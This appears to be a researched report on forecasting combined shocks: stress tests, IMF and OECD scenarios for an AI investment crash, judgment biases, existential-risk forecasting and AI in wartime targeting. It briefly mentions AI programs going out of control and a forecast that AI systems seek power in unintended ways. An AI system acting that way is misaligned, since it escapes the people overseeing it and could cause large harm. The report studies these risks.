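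The formula also shows that holding everything else steady can be unrealistic. With a correlation of 0.5, a two-standard-deviation fall in shares has a distance of 2.31 if oil stays at its average price, the same as if oil also jumps by two standard deviations. The most plausible scenario with such a fall in shares has oil one standard deviation above average, at a distance of 2.00. Breuer and colleagues recommend that any test specifying only some of the shocks set the others to their expected values given the stated ones. An AI forecast that includes a financial crisis but keeps energy and trade normal breaks this rule if the shocks are linked.

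Searching for the worst case can also give a different answer from making every shock equally large. Suppose each standard deviation of falling share prices costs an AI developer $5 million, each standard deviation of rising energy prices costs it $1 million, and the two are uncorrelated. A scenario with both at two standard deviations costs $12 million. The worst scenario at the same distance from the expected values costs $14.4 million, with shares 2.8 standard deviations down and energy only 0.6 up. The developer can use this result to decide where to look for protection, and Breuer and colleagues count such guidance among the requirements for a good stress test.

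Some earlier methods searched a region with a fixed probability, such as the 95% of outcomes closest to the average. That region grows as the analyst adds variables. With two uncorrelated variables it extends 2.45 standard deviations from the average, and with ten it extends 4.28. Adding eight variables that have no effect on a bank would therefore make its worst loss look about 75% larger. Breuer and colleagues avoid this by fixing the distance from the average instead of the probability.

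Investors can use the same measure to check their own scenarios. *A Triptych Approach for Reverse Stress Testing of Complex Portfolios* (2019) calculates the probability of an outcome no more extreme than the investor's scenario. If this shows the scenario is too far-fetched, the method suggests a more plausible version.

These estimates all rely on correlations from past data, and extreme shocks may be more strongly linked than small ones, as the discussion of tail dependence showed. The 1 in 3,000 figure is the least reliable in the table, because very large shocks are more common in financial markets than the bell curve implies and because a small error in the correlation changes the figure a lot. With a correlation of −0.4 instead of −0.5, the chance would be about 1 in 790.

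### Official scenarios for a fall in AI investment

In 2026 the IMF and the OECD began treating AI as a possible source of the next crisis as well as a cause of growth. The effects below are relative to the baseline forecast unless the table gives a growth rate.

| Scenario | Shocks | Effect on the world economy |
|---|---|---|
| IMF, April | Long energy disruption, rising inflation expectations, tighter credit | Growth of about 2% in 2026, against 3.1% in the main forecast |
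| OECD, June | Energy prices 50% higher than futures markets implied for about a year | Growth of 2.1% in 2026 and 1.8% in 2027 |
| IMF, October | AI or its profits disappoint, US investment falls, shares crash | Up to 1.3 points off growth in 2028 |
| OECD, December | High energy prices, a further fall in shares, higher risk premiums | 0.7 points off growth in 2027 and 0.6 in 2028 |
| Bloomberg, December | US shares fall 20%, credit tightens, data center investment pauses | GDP 1.3% lower in the first year |

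In April the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) listed an AI correction as a risk separate from its severe scenario. In June the OECD (2026) said that a long energy disruption would particularly endanger the technology sector, but its scenario was about energy prices.

*IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (凤凰网, 2026) summarizes a Wall Street Journal report on three scenarios that the IMF had for AI itself by October. In the best, AI raises productivity and growth is strong without much inflation. In another, AI works but chipmakers can't keep up with demand, so inflation and interest rates rise before the benefits arrive. In the worst, investors lose confidence, US investment and Asian exports fall, and the dollar weakens. The IMF says this could also happen if complex AI programs went out of control or someone used AI for a devastating cyberattack. It calls none of the scenarios a forecast and doesn't say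 which is most likely.

The worst scenario comes on top of an energy shock that the IMF already expects. In its baseline, the IMF assumes that the Strait of Hormuz stays closed until March 2027 (Xinhua, *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct*, 2026). It also assumes that AI demand will moderate (Kurtenbach, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*, 2026), so the baseline already includes some cooling of the AI boom.

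The OECD's December scenario combines the energy and AI shocks. The OECD's chief economist, Stefano Scarpetta, called it "a pretty doom and gloom scenario" (Common Dreams, *‘A Pretty Doom and Gloom Scenario’*, 2026). AIAIAI.FYI's *OECD lifts 2026 global growth to 3.2%* (2026) notes that it is not the baseline, which has global growth of 3.3% in both 2027 and 2028. The scenario would lower growth to about 2.6% in 2027, a slowdown but not a world recession.

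The OECD's combination of shocks does less damage than the IMF's AI crash or the Bloomberg scenario, which 冯 (2026), in *全球经济面临哪些AI风险*, attributes to the analyst Ana Galvao. A scenario with more shocks is not necessarily more severe, because the size of the shocks matters too. The combined total also doesn't show whether the shocks make each other worse. To find out, an economist would have to run the model with higher energy prices alone, with the fall in share prices alone, and then with both.

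The war on Iran shows how much such estimates depend on how people respond. The IMF estimated that closing the strait would have cut world growth by 0.9 points in 2026 if nobody had adapted. Rerouted oil, extra production elsewhere and the use of stocks reduced this to about 0.3 points, so an analyst who ignored these responses would have overestimated the harm about threefold. However, fewer buffers would be left for a second shock. According to the OECD, as reported in Xinhua's *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026), many households have been drawing on their savings and government support has put more strain on public finances.

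AI forecasters need to be careful about borrowing these scenarios, because in some of them the crash begins when AI falls short of expectations. Combining that crash with a forecast of rapid AI progress would be close to a contradiction. But the IMF's April report describes how competition between AI companies could reduce their profits even if AI delivers the expected productivity gains. Investment could then collapse while AI kept improving, at least for a time.

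The OECD also warns that such a crash could delay or cancel data centers through the financial route described earlier. Falling chip values could make this worse. The OECD says the computing power that a dollar buys in leading AI chips grows by 49% a year. At that rate, a two-year-old chip is worth about 45% of its original price, because that much now buys the same power in a new chip. A company that used its chips as security for a loan might then be unable to borrow again, much like a bank whose assets lose value in a crisis. So far the chip shortage has helped offset this loss of value. The danger is greatest if demand falls just as many new chips arrive.

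### Starting from the failure

A reverse stress test starts from a failure, such as a bank running out of capital, and looks for events that would cause it. This is useful when nobody knows which scenario to fear, and it makes it harder for managers to pick a scenario they know they can survive.

A hypothetical AI developer spends $10 billion a year, with $6 billion coming from customers and $4 billion from investors. It must spend $6 billion on compute under signed contracts. The other $4 billion is flexible and includes $500 million for safety work. Testing new models properly before release costs at least $300 million, so the safety program fails if its budget drops below that.

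If managers cut all flexible spending evenly, safety work falls below its minimum once flexible spending has shrunk by 40%, or $1.6 billion. A shortfall of only 16% of the developer's total budget is enough to cause this, because the developer can't cut its compute contracts. That shortfall could arise if investors provided 40% less, if customers spent 27% less, or if the contracts became 27% more expensive, which could happen if their price follows the cost of power and chips.

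Smaller shocks would be enough to cause failure if they came together. Suppose the annual standard deviation is 20% for investment and 10% each for revenue and compute costs, and each pair of shocks has a correlation of 0.5. The most plausible combination that causes failure is then a 17% fall in investment, an 8% fall in revenue and an 8% rise in compute costs. Each shock is less than one standard deviation, so a manager who looked at them one by one would probably not worry.

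The developer could instead decide in advance to pay for the $300 million minimum before any other flexible spending. The program would then fail only if the developer lost $3.7 billion. The table gives the yearly chance of failure, again assuming bell curves.

| How managers make cuts | Loss that stops the safety program | Chance if shocks are unrelated | Chance if shocks are linked |
|---|---|---|---|
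| All flexible spending shrinks evenly | $1.6 billion | 8.5% | 16% |
| The safety minimum comes first | $3.7 billion | 0.08% | 1.2% |

Protecting the minimum makes failure much less likely, with or without the links. The links roughly double the chance of failure when cuts are even, but multiply it by about 15 when the minimum is protected first. Someone who ignored the links would therefore be more overconfident about protecting the minimum, even though it is the better plan.

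The rule is only useful if managers follow it when money is short, and they would be under pressure to spend the $300 million on a product that could bring in customers. The rule should also reserve a fixed amount of computing time, because the same budget would buy fewer safety tests in a chip shortage.

### Where the comparison with banks fails

There is no agreed way to calculate the harm that AI would do in a given scenario. Bank supervisors can base their loss estimates on many thousands of defaults in past recessions. The OECD has attempted a similar estimate for the United States and, as 冯 reports, puts the cost of a severe AI incident at $11 billion to $85 billion. The incidents range from failures of AI in business software to AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. These estimates don't cover how often such incidents will happen or whether a recession would make them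 more common. The OECD also says it isn't clear whether an AI incident would spread through the banks, though cyberattacks on banks have caused depositors to withdraw money and lending to fall.

AI has no agreed pass mark either. A bank's minimum capital is partly a convention, and Dexia showed that it can be badly chosen, but everyone knows what it is and supervisors can enforce it. People disagree about which AI harms matter most and how much risk is acceptable, so they would disagree about whether a developer had passed. Capital also covers any kind of loss, whether from mortgages or government bonds. Nothing in AI safety is as flexible, since a team that tests whether a model could help make weapons can't make up for a failure in the systems that monitor agents.

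AI also changes too quickly for a fixed test. The stress test model for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac went out of date over several years, but a test of AI risk could go out of date with the next AI release. Developers would also learn what the test measures and might prepare only for that.

The safety program in the example avoids some of these problems because its test is whether it can still pay for testing a new model, which requires no estimate of the harm an untested one would do. Other organizations use stress tests without any single measure of loss. The Climate Centre's *Stress-testing systems*, a guide to risks that combine or set off one another, has users define the system, choose the stresses, test them and explore solutions. An AI company could do the same in an afternoon by asking its staff who would test the next model if investors withdrew in the same month that its cloud supplier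 began rationing compute.

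## How well can people and AI models judge combined events?

Every method described so far requires someone to judge how events combine. A stress tester has to decide how far shares would fall in a year when oil prices jump, and a cross-impact matrix requires an estimate of the chance of a financial crisis after a war. People make two opposite mistakes. They sometimes rate a detailed combination of events as more likely than one of the events alone, and they sometimes treat linked events as unrelated.

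### The conjunction fallacy

The chance that two events both happen can't be higher than the chance of either one. A judgment that breaks this rule is a conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described a woman called Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about social justice. They asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. Of these students, 85% chose the second answer, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

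Tversky and Kahneman found the same error in forecasts. In 1982 they questioned 245 students and 115 attendees of a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most of the attendees were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance of an event in 1983, and another estimated the chance of the same event together with a plausible cause.

| Who answered | Event alone | Event with a cause |
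|---|---|---|
| Students | Flood in North America that drowns over 1,000 people: 2.2% | Californian earthquake that causes such a flood: 3.1% |
| Congress participants | US and Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations: 0.14% | Soviet invasion of Poland, and the suspension: 0.47% |
| Congress participants | US oil consumption falls 30%: 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically, and consumption falls 30%: 0.36% |

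The forecasters rated an invasion and a suspension together as more than three times as likely as the suspension alone. Each person saw only one version, so nobody gave two contradictory answers. People usually see forecasts this way too, since the reader of a scenario rarely sees a separate estimate for its last event.

Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is if its cause happens, and that this higher probability raises their estimate of the chance that both happen. In the earlier Taiwan example, a financial crisis was 70% likely if the chip supply was disrupted, but the chance of both was only 7%. Someone who starts from 70% may well not lower their estimate enough.

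### Do people misread the question?

The main challenge to this interpretation is that people may not take "probability" in its mathematical sense. Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The ‘Conjunction Fallacy’ Revisited*, gave the Linda problem to 18 students in Munich, and 15 broke the conjunction rule. They then asked the students to explain the word "probability" to an imaginary person who didn't know it. Only 7 of the 39 explanations were mathematical. If a student thinks the question is which description of Linda is more plausible, "feminist bank teller" is a reasonable answer.

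Hertwig and Gigerenzer predicted that people would make fewer errors if asked how many people fit each description, because "how many" has only a mathematical meaning. Tversky and Kahneman had already found that such changes in wording reduce errors. They asked students about men in British Columbia and counted how many students thought that men over 55 who had had a heart attack outnumbered all men who had had one.

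| What the students estimated | Share who made the error |
|---|---|
| The percentage of men in each of the two groups | 65% |
| The same, after the percentage of men over 55 | 31% |
| The number of men in each group, out of 100 | 25% |
| The same, after the number of men over 55 | 11% |

Kahneman and Hertwig later tested their disagreement together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. They asked participants how many of 100 people like Linda fitted a description (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001, *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*). In two of the three experiments, participants gave higher numbers for feminist bank tellers than for bank tellers even when the wording ruled out a loose reading of "and". For a second character, a dropout called James, this happened in only one experiment.

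Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, repeated the test with 1,032 people. On average, people estimated that about 10 of 100 women like Linda were bank tellers and about 19 were feminist bank tellers. But the error depends on the story, and it disappeared for James, where the average estimates were 18 Republicans and 15 Republican artists.

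Some people make the error even when they know the exact odds. *Probability errors in adults' and children's decision-making* (Marshall and Meins, 2026) describes a game in which a single player wins by drawing a blue chip from a bag where two of the ten chips are blue, a 20% chance. A team of two wins if both players draw blue, one from an identical bag and the other from a bag where eight of the ten chips are blue. The team's chance is 0.2 × 0.8, or 16%, yet in an earlier study 29% of adults expected the team to win. In the paper's own experiments, adults who made this kind of error also tended to make the Linda error, a pattern that misreading a word can't explain.

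The heart attack results matter most to a forecaster of shocks because they suggest a simple remedy. An analyst can ask experts for the chance of each event before asking about the combination, and can phrase every question as a count out of 1,000 imagined years.

### Treating linked events as independent

Multiplying the chances of two events can lead to the opposite mistake. If a war and a power shortage each have a 10% chance, multiplying gives a 1% chance of both, but in the calm-and-stressed world described earlier the chance is 2%. The New York Fed's staff made a similar mistake in 2007, when they saw the risk of a financial crisis but didn't connect it to jobs.

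Multiplying the probabilities of several steps is correct if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Hadshar reproduces a calculation of this type by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who estimated the chance that AI systems would seek power in unintended ways by 2070 and do more than $1 trillion of damage. He gave the steps probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40% and 65%, which multiply to about 14%. In a long chain, small errors in the same direction compound. If each of the four figures were ten percentage points lower, the product would be about 6%.

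A forecaster can make both mistakes in the same forecast. Ten shocks form 45 pairs, and a vivid story makes only one or two of them seem likely. The forecaster could easily overestimate the probability of those pairs and underestimate the rest by multiplying the shocks' separate probabilities.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The 2022 tournament is the best-known attempt to have the same people carefully estimate the risks of several global disasters. The Forecasting Research Institute, which also runs the LEAP panel, recruited 169 people, about half superforecasters and half experts. From June to October, they forecast the risks of catastrophe, meaning the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction, meaning fewer than 5,000 survivors. They worked in teams and could earn money for accuracy and for persuasive arguments. The table gives the superforecasters'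 median estimates for the period to 2100, taken from Hadshar.

| Cause | Catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% |
| Engineered and natural pathogens | 1.8% | 0.012% |
| Non-human causes, such as asteroids | 0.05% | 0.0043% |
| Sum of the four | 7.98% | 0.47% |
| Total, from a separate question | 9.05% | 1% |

The experts were more worried. The median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The AI specialists put the risk from AI alone at 12% for catastrophe and 3% for extinction.

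The superforecasters' total for catastrophe is about one percentage point higher than the sum of their estimates for the four causes, and their total for extinction is more than twice the sum. The totals couldn't exceed the sums if those were the only causes, so the participants may have had other causes or combinations in mind. For example, a war and an epidemic that each killed 6% of humanity would probably count toward the catastrophe total but toward neither cause.

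Part of the gap may also come from using medians. Suppose three people put AI risk at 1%, 1% and 10%, and nuclear risk at 1%, 10% and 1%. Both medians are 1%, but the three totals are about 2%, 11% and 11%, so the median total is 11%. This effect is smaller when the same people give the highest estimates for every risk. In the tournament, participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher estimates for pathogens and nuclear weapons.

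That pattern shows that some people are more pessimistic than others, not that they think the catastrophes are linked. The gap isn't a sign of links either. The chance of at least one of the four catastrophes would be 7.8% if they were independent, but only 4% if they always came together. Links make overlap more common and so lower that chance, while the superforecasters' estimate of it was too high.

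The format of a question can greatly change people's answers about rare events. A reader of the institute's announcement noted that members of the public who answered in odds, such as 1 in 1,000, gave risk estimates about a million times lower than those who answered in percentages. An employee of the institute replied that the researchers had been surprised by the size of the effect, but expected it to be smaller for experts and superforecasters. The effect could matter for combinations of unlikely shocks, since these are also rare events.

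Months of discussion changed few participants' minds. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest that participants may have looked for evidence that confirmed their views, since nobody could prove them wrong for decades.

Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, though both underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and experts 8.6%, before it won one in July 2025. Individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple rule that predicts no change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, but that rule would miss any shock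 that did occur.

The institute also found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on these questions and their views on long-term risk, so the results so far can't settle whether the worried experts or the calmer superforecasters are right about 2100.

### Conditional trees

From May 2022 to October 2023, a period that included the tournament, the institute looked for nearer events that would help forecasters predict distant ones. It asked 21 AI experts to build conditional trees, which *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes as simplified Bayesian networks of forecasting questions. The last question was whether AI would cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. The experts proposed earlier events that might change the answer, and skilled generalist forecasters also took part.

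An event is informative if learning whether it happened would move the forecast a lot on average. Suppose the estimated chance of some disaster is 2%. A warning event with a 10% chance of happening would raise the estimate to 11%, and its absence would lower it to 1%. The average change is 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1, or 1.8 points. Another event has a 50% chance of happening and would move the estimate only to 2.5% if it happened or 1.5% if it didn't, an average change of 0.5 points. The first event is better to watch, even though it probably won't happen. In both cases, the two new estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must average to the original 2%, so forecasters can use this to check their answers.

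Metaculus published the four most informative questions from *Conditional Trees* (2024) and asked its users to forecast the chance of extinction given each answer. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* recruited 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about that risk. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* explains why conditional questions suit such a study. If everyone answers many of them about the same outcome, the answers show which events affect each person's forecast.

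Conditional answers can also reveal hidden assumptions. In a survey after the tournament, 78 superforecasters gave a median 1% chance of human extinction by 2100 if AGI arrived by 2070, and a 0.225% chance of extinction caused by AI whether or not AGI arrived by then. If both figures describe the same risk, they imply at most a 22.5% chance of AGI by 2070 (0.225% divided by 1%). The two questions were worded slightly differently, so this limit is only approximate, but a good place to start is asking these forecasters whether they believe it.

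### Why a conditional forecast is not a causal effect

Suppose a forecaster wants to know how a recession would affect AI spending. In this invented example, one year in five has a war. War makes a recession more likely, and it also makes heavy AI spending more likely because armies buy AI systems.

| | War years | Peace years | All years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a recession | 60% | 10% | 20% |
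| Chance of heavy AI spending if there is a recession | 70% | 30% | 54% |
| Chance of heavy AI spending if there is no recession | 80% | 40% | 44% |

A recession lowers the chance of heavy spending by ten percentage points in both war and peace. Yet over all years, heavy spending is ten points more likely when there is a recession. This happens because heavy spending is more common in war, and 60% of recession years are war years, compared with 10% of other years.

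Both figures are correct, but for different questions. A chip supplier that knows only that there is a recession should put the chance of heavy AI spending at 54%. A government that wants to know whether preventing recessions would help AI companies needs the ten-point loss. If it used the conditional forecast, it would wrongly conclude that recessions are good for AI spending. It can avoid this mistake by asking about war and peace separately, but only if someone has thought of war as a common cause of recessions and heavy AI spending.

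### Conditional questions on Metaculus and in markets

Metaculus, a public forecasting site, introduced conditional pairs in February 2023. A user picks one question as the condition and another as the outcome, and forecasters estimate the probability of the outcome both if the condition happens and if it doesn't. In the site's example, the chance that Alphabet, Google's parent company, declines might depend on the market share of the rival search engine Bing. Only a conditional or joint question reveals whether forecasters agree about how two events are connected. Metaculus points out that two people can agree on each event separately and still disagree about the connection.

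Once the condition is settled, the site cancels the forecasts for the branch that didn't happen. If a blockade of Taiwan has a 5% chance, there is a 95% chance that forecasts on the blockade branch will never count toward anyone's record.

Prediction markets have the same problem. A trader can bet that there will be a chip shortage if there is a blockade, and gets the stake back if there is no blockade. Suppose the blockade has a 2% chance, and a contract that should cost 60 cents sells for 50. A trader who spends $100 buys 200 contracts and expects to make $20 if the blockade happens. Allowing for the 98% chance of a refund, the expected profit is 40 cents, much less than the $4 the money would earn in a year at 4% interest. Traders have little reason to correct the price, so conditional prices are least reliable for rare shocks.

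Market prices don't measure causes either. In the recession example, well-informed traders would correctly raise the price of a contract on heavy AI spending given a recession to 54 cents.

### AI models as forecasters

AI models could help judge combined events because they don't get tired. A 40-event matrix requires 1,560 conditional probabilities. Experts may give up partway through, but a model can estimate them all in minutes.

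By late 2025, models had come close to the best human forecasters on single events. In ForecastBench, a test that the Forecasting Research Institute launched in 2024, people and models forecast events that haven't happened yet. It uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. In October 2025, after an adjustment for the difficulty of the questions, superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. The institute extrapolated the trend and expected models to match superforecasters in about November 2026. Models have improved a great deal since October 2025, so the gap then is a poor guide to today's.

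A good score on separate events doesn't show that a model's answers are consistent with each other. Paleka and colleagues developed a way to check this in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, which predates the newest models. They asked models about logically related events and measured how much a trader could win by betting against the answers. Suppose a model gives war a 10% chance, a financial crisis a 40% chance if there is a war, and both together an 8% chance. The first two answers imply a 4% chance of both. At those odds, a trader could spend 4 cents to build a bet that pays $1 if both happen, then sell the model the same bet for 8 cents, making 4 cents whatever happens.

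The models Paleka and colleagues tested contradicted themselves, and those that did so less tended to forecast more accurately. Researchers can therefore learn something about a model's accuracy without waiting years for outcomes.

Consistency is still a weak test of how accurately a model judges linked shocks. A model that treats every pair of events as independent would give consistent probabilities but miss every link between them. A user could also get consistent probabilities by asking a model for one full table of joint probabilities and calculating the rest from it. That would remove the trader's profit but wouldn't correct a bad estimate in the table.

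### Scoring joint forecasts

Two events have four possible combined outcomes. Scoring a forecast on all four together can reward a forecaster for correctly judging how the events are linked, which scoring each event alone can't do. Suppose two forecasters both give war and a power shortage a 10% chance each, but one treats them as independent and the other uses the linked figures from the calm-and-stressed world. Scoring each event alone would give both forecasters the same score.

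| Outcome in one year | Forecaster who assumes independence | Forecaster who assumes a link | Evidence for the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both happen | 1% | 2% | Doubles the odds |
| Exactly one happens | 18% | 16% | Cuts the odds by 11% |
| Neither happens | 81% | 82% | Raises the odds by 1% |

If the link is real, a year with both events is strong evidence for it, but such a year comes about once in 50 years. Most years barely distinguish the two forecasters, so it would take about 590 years of results, on average, to favor the second forecaster by 20 to 1. The Brier score barely distinguishes them either. On the question of whether both events happen, the first forecaster's score would be worse by only 0.0001 on average, compared with a gap of 0.02 between superforecasters and the best model in 2025.

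Researchers can test forecasts of combined events faster by scoring many countries at once, though a single war or financial crisis can affect most of them, so 60 countries give much less evidence than 60 independent tests. They can also score pairs of milder, more common shocks, such as a 10% rise in electricity prices and a one-month delay in chip deliveries. A forecaster who judges those pairs badly probably shouldn't be trusted on rare ones. Judging them well is weaker evidence of skill on rare pairs, because extreme shocks may be linked even when small ones are not.

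Because some questions won't have answers for decades, the tournament's organizers also used reciprocal scoring, which rewards participants for predicting what the other participants will say. Those who did well at this gave lower estimates of catastrophic risk. But the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting one another, and Hadshar notes that they are a fairly small community whose members have often discussed forecasts together. The method may therefore have rewarded familiarity with a group's opinions instead of knowledge of the risks.

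*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that governments should not use such numbers. The objection is at least as strong for rare combinations of shocks, because forecasters get even less feedback on combinations than on single events. But a government can still rule out some estimates without feedback, such as one that makes two shocks more likely to happen together than one of them is to happen at all.

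## Do simultaneous crises make AI more dangerous?

The earlier sections mostly cover how outside shocks change the pace of AI. Shocks could also change how much harm AI does at a given level of ability. A system that proposes targets for an air force may be as capable in peacetime as in war, but in war the people using it have less time to check its work. The overall effect is uncertain, because a crisis can also slow AI down or push governments to regulate it.

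### The argument

The case that crises make AI more dangerous rests on four premises:

- Crises take up officials' attention. A government coping with a war and an energy shortage has less time to write rules for AI or enforce them.
- Crises reward fast deployment. When a hospital is full or an army is under fire, a tool that works most of the time looks better than a careful trial that ends next year.
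- Crises weaken cooperation between states. Rivals who fear each other are less likely to share information about accidents or agree on limits, and more likely to race.
- Crises leave less spare capacity to absorb an AI failure. A power grid that is already short of fuel copes worse with a faulty control system or an AI-assisted cyberattack.

Any one of these effects could raise the risk on its own, but simultaneous crises are especially dangerous only if two crises do more than twice the damage of one. That is plausible for spare capacity, which can cover one emergency and run out in the next. It is less plausible for attention, because a financial crisis can't distract senior officials much further if a war already occupies all of them.

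### The contrary case

Crises can also make AI less dangerous. A financial crisis can cut the money available for training large models, which delays the more capable systems that worry many researchers most. A frightening event can make officials pay attention to a danger they had ignored. Crises can lead rivals to talk, as when the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 led the United States and the Soviet Union to set up a direct line the following year. And if a recession slows the adoption of AI, fewer essential services will depend on it when it fails.

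A funding crisis could raise the risk from AI for a year or two and lower it later. A shortage of money delays future models but leaves existing ones in use, and managers may cut safety work along with everything else. There is little evidence to test this so far, because the largest technology companies have kept increasing their spending through the war on Iran.

### COVID-19

The pandemic is a test of whether a crisis distracts officials. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, cite writers who warned at the time of governments neglecting climate change and nuclear proliferation. Those writers did not measure the neglect, and at least one important piece of AI policy went ahead. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, while much of Europe was still under restrictions. The officials who draft technology laws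 mostly don't buy vaccines, so a health emergency may distract ministers without stopping the drafting.

The pandemic also seems to have sped up AI deployment, at least for surveillance. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, cites David Lyon's work on how pandemic measures accelerated the adoption of AI monitoring. But a 2019 study by Steven Feldstein, quoted by Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, found that such systems were already spreading to more countries, and faster, than experts had commonly understood. To estimate the pandemic's effect, a researcher would have to compare adoption after 2020 with what that earlier trend implied.

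Health software would be a better test, because hospitals record what happens to their patients. Researchers could compare the error rates of tools that hospitals adopted in a hurry in 2020 with the error rates of similar tools that went through normal checks. Faster adoption is only dangerous if the hurried tools are worse, or if hospitals keep using them after the emergency without checking them.

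### The Minab school strike

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the town of Minab. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the US strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The US military was using Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from the software company Palantir. Newsweek reported in November that Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

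The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by late November, so AI's part in the strike is still in dispute. The fullest account comes from Bloomberg, which interviewed officials involved in the inquiry. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a partisan newsletter, relays the inquiry's findings that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI all contributed. Its headline goes further than the findings, which don't single out AI. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target.

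Others play down the role of AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. David Petraeus, a retired US general, believes a human made the final decision. Anthropic's Claude model is part of the targeting platform, but the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he didn't know what role it had played in the strike (Stan 2026, *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*).

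Petraeus could be right, but that wouldn't settle the matter. A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds. Planners may have prepared many of them before the war, and several teams could have worked at once, so nobody can infer from the total how long anyone spent on the school. But if a reviewer had only a few minutes and trusted the recommendation, human approval would have been a weak safeguard.

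According to *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026), the military had not adequately updated its intelligence record after the site changed. This was the most basic error, and it did not require AI. The United States also blamed outdated maps, among other mistakes, for its 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. AI may have made such an error more likely to go unnoticed, because it let the military act on old records faster than people could recheck them.

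The Minab strike supports only part of the argument about crises. It came on the first day of the war, so the war can't have caused the staffing cuts or the outdated record, which were peacetime failures, or the decision to buy Maven. The war did change the number of targets and how fast people had to approve them, which fits the premise that crises reward speed.

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, examined early US experiments with AI targeting for air strikes in Somalia. It found that civilian harm rose when the military introduced AI, and found no evidence that the technology reduced it. The timing doesn't prove that AI caused the increase, since the military may have changed its tactics or the number of strikes in the same period.

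The aftermath gives some support to the opposite view. By September, while the war was still going on, US Central Command had tightened its targeting procedures (The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026)) and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. That could help if the software compares old records with new images and flags the differences. If it checks one outdated record against another, it will repeat the mistake and make it seem more certain.

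### Talks between the United States and China

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, cooperated more on AI in the autumn of 2026, despite the war and the fuel shock. After a summit in September, the US government announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, Axios reported. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as the columnist Catherine Thorbecke noted in December. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America, no written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

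These talks are good evidence that a crisis does not always weaken cooperation, but weak evidence that crises improve it. The two governments may have been responding to AI's rapid progress, and might have met without a war. The United States and China were also not fighting each other. During a blockade of Taiwan, the incident channel would be far more useful than it is today, but either side might stop answering it.

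### Existential risk factors

The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential, for example through extinction or a permanent collapse. A crisis can also contribute to such a catastrophe indirectly. Ord calls anything that raises the chance of one, or weakens the response to it, an existential risk factor, whether or not it is an existential risk itself. He borrowed the approach from health research, where analysts ask how much illness would disappear if nobody smoked, since smoking raises the chance of several diseases without being one.

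Ord's main example is a war between great powers, which could push countries to use nuclear weapons, develop new biological weapons, or build advanced AI without adequate safety work. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at about one in six, and guesses that removing the risk of great-power war might remove as much as a tenth of that, or about 1.7 percentage points.

*Great power conflict*, by the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, gives a guess of 0.05% to 2% for the risk that war itself will cause such a catastrophe within a century. The top of that range is 40 times the bottom. Ord's estimate is broader because it includes catastrophes that a war would make more likely later. Both estimates are judgments that no one can check against past cases.

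Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen reverse the direction of the idea. Ord asks how a war would raise the risk from AI, while they ask how AI that already exists raises the risk of wars, pandemics and other catastrophes. They trace several routes:

- Rivalry over AI may heighten tension between states and divert money from other dangers.
- AI-driven social media may spread false information, which makes it harder to manage a pandemic or climate change.
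- AI surveillance may help a repressive government stay in power permanently.

They judge rivalry between states to be the most important factor because it affects five of the six sources of existential risk they consider. They acknowledge that counting sources is a crude method, since it ignores how large each effect is.

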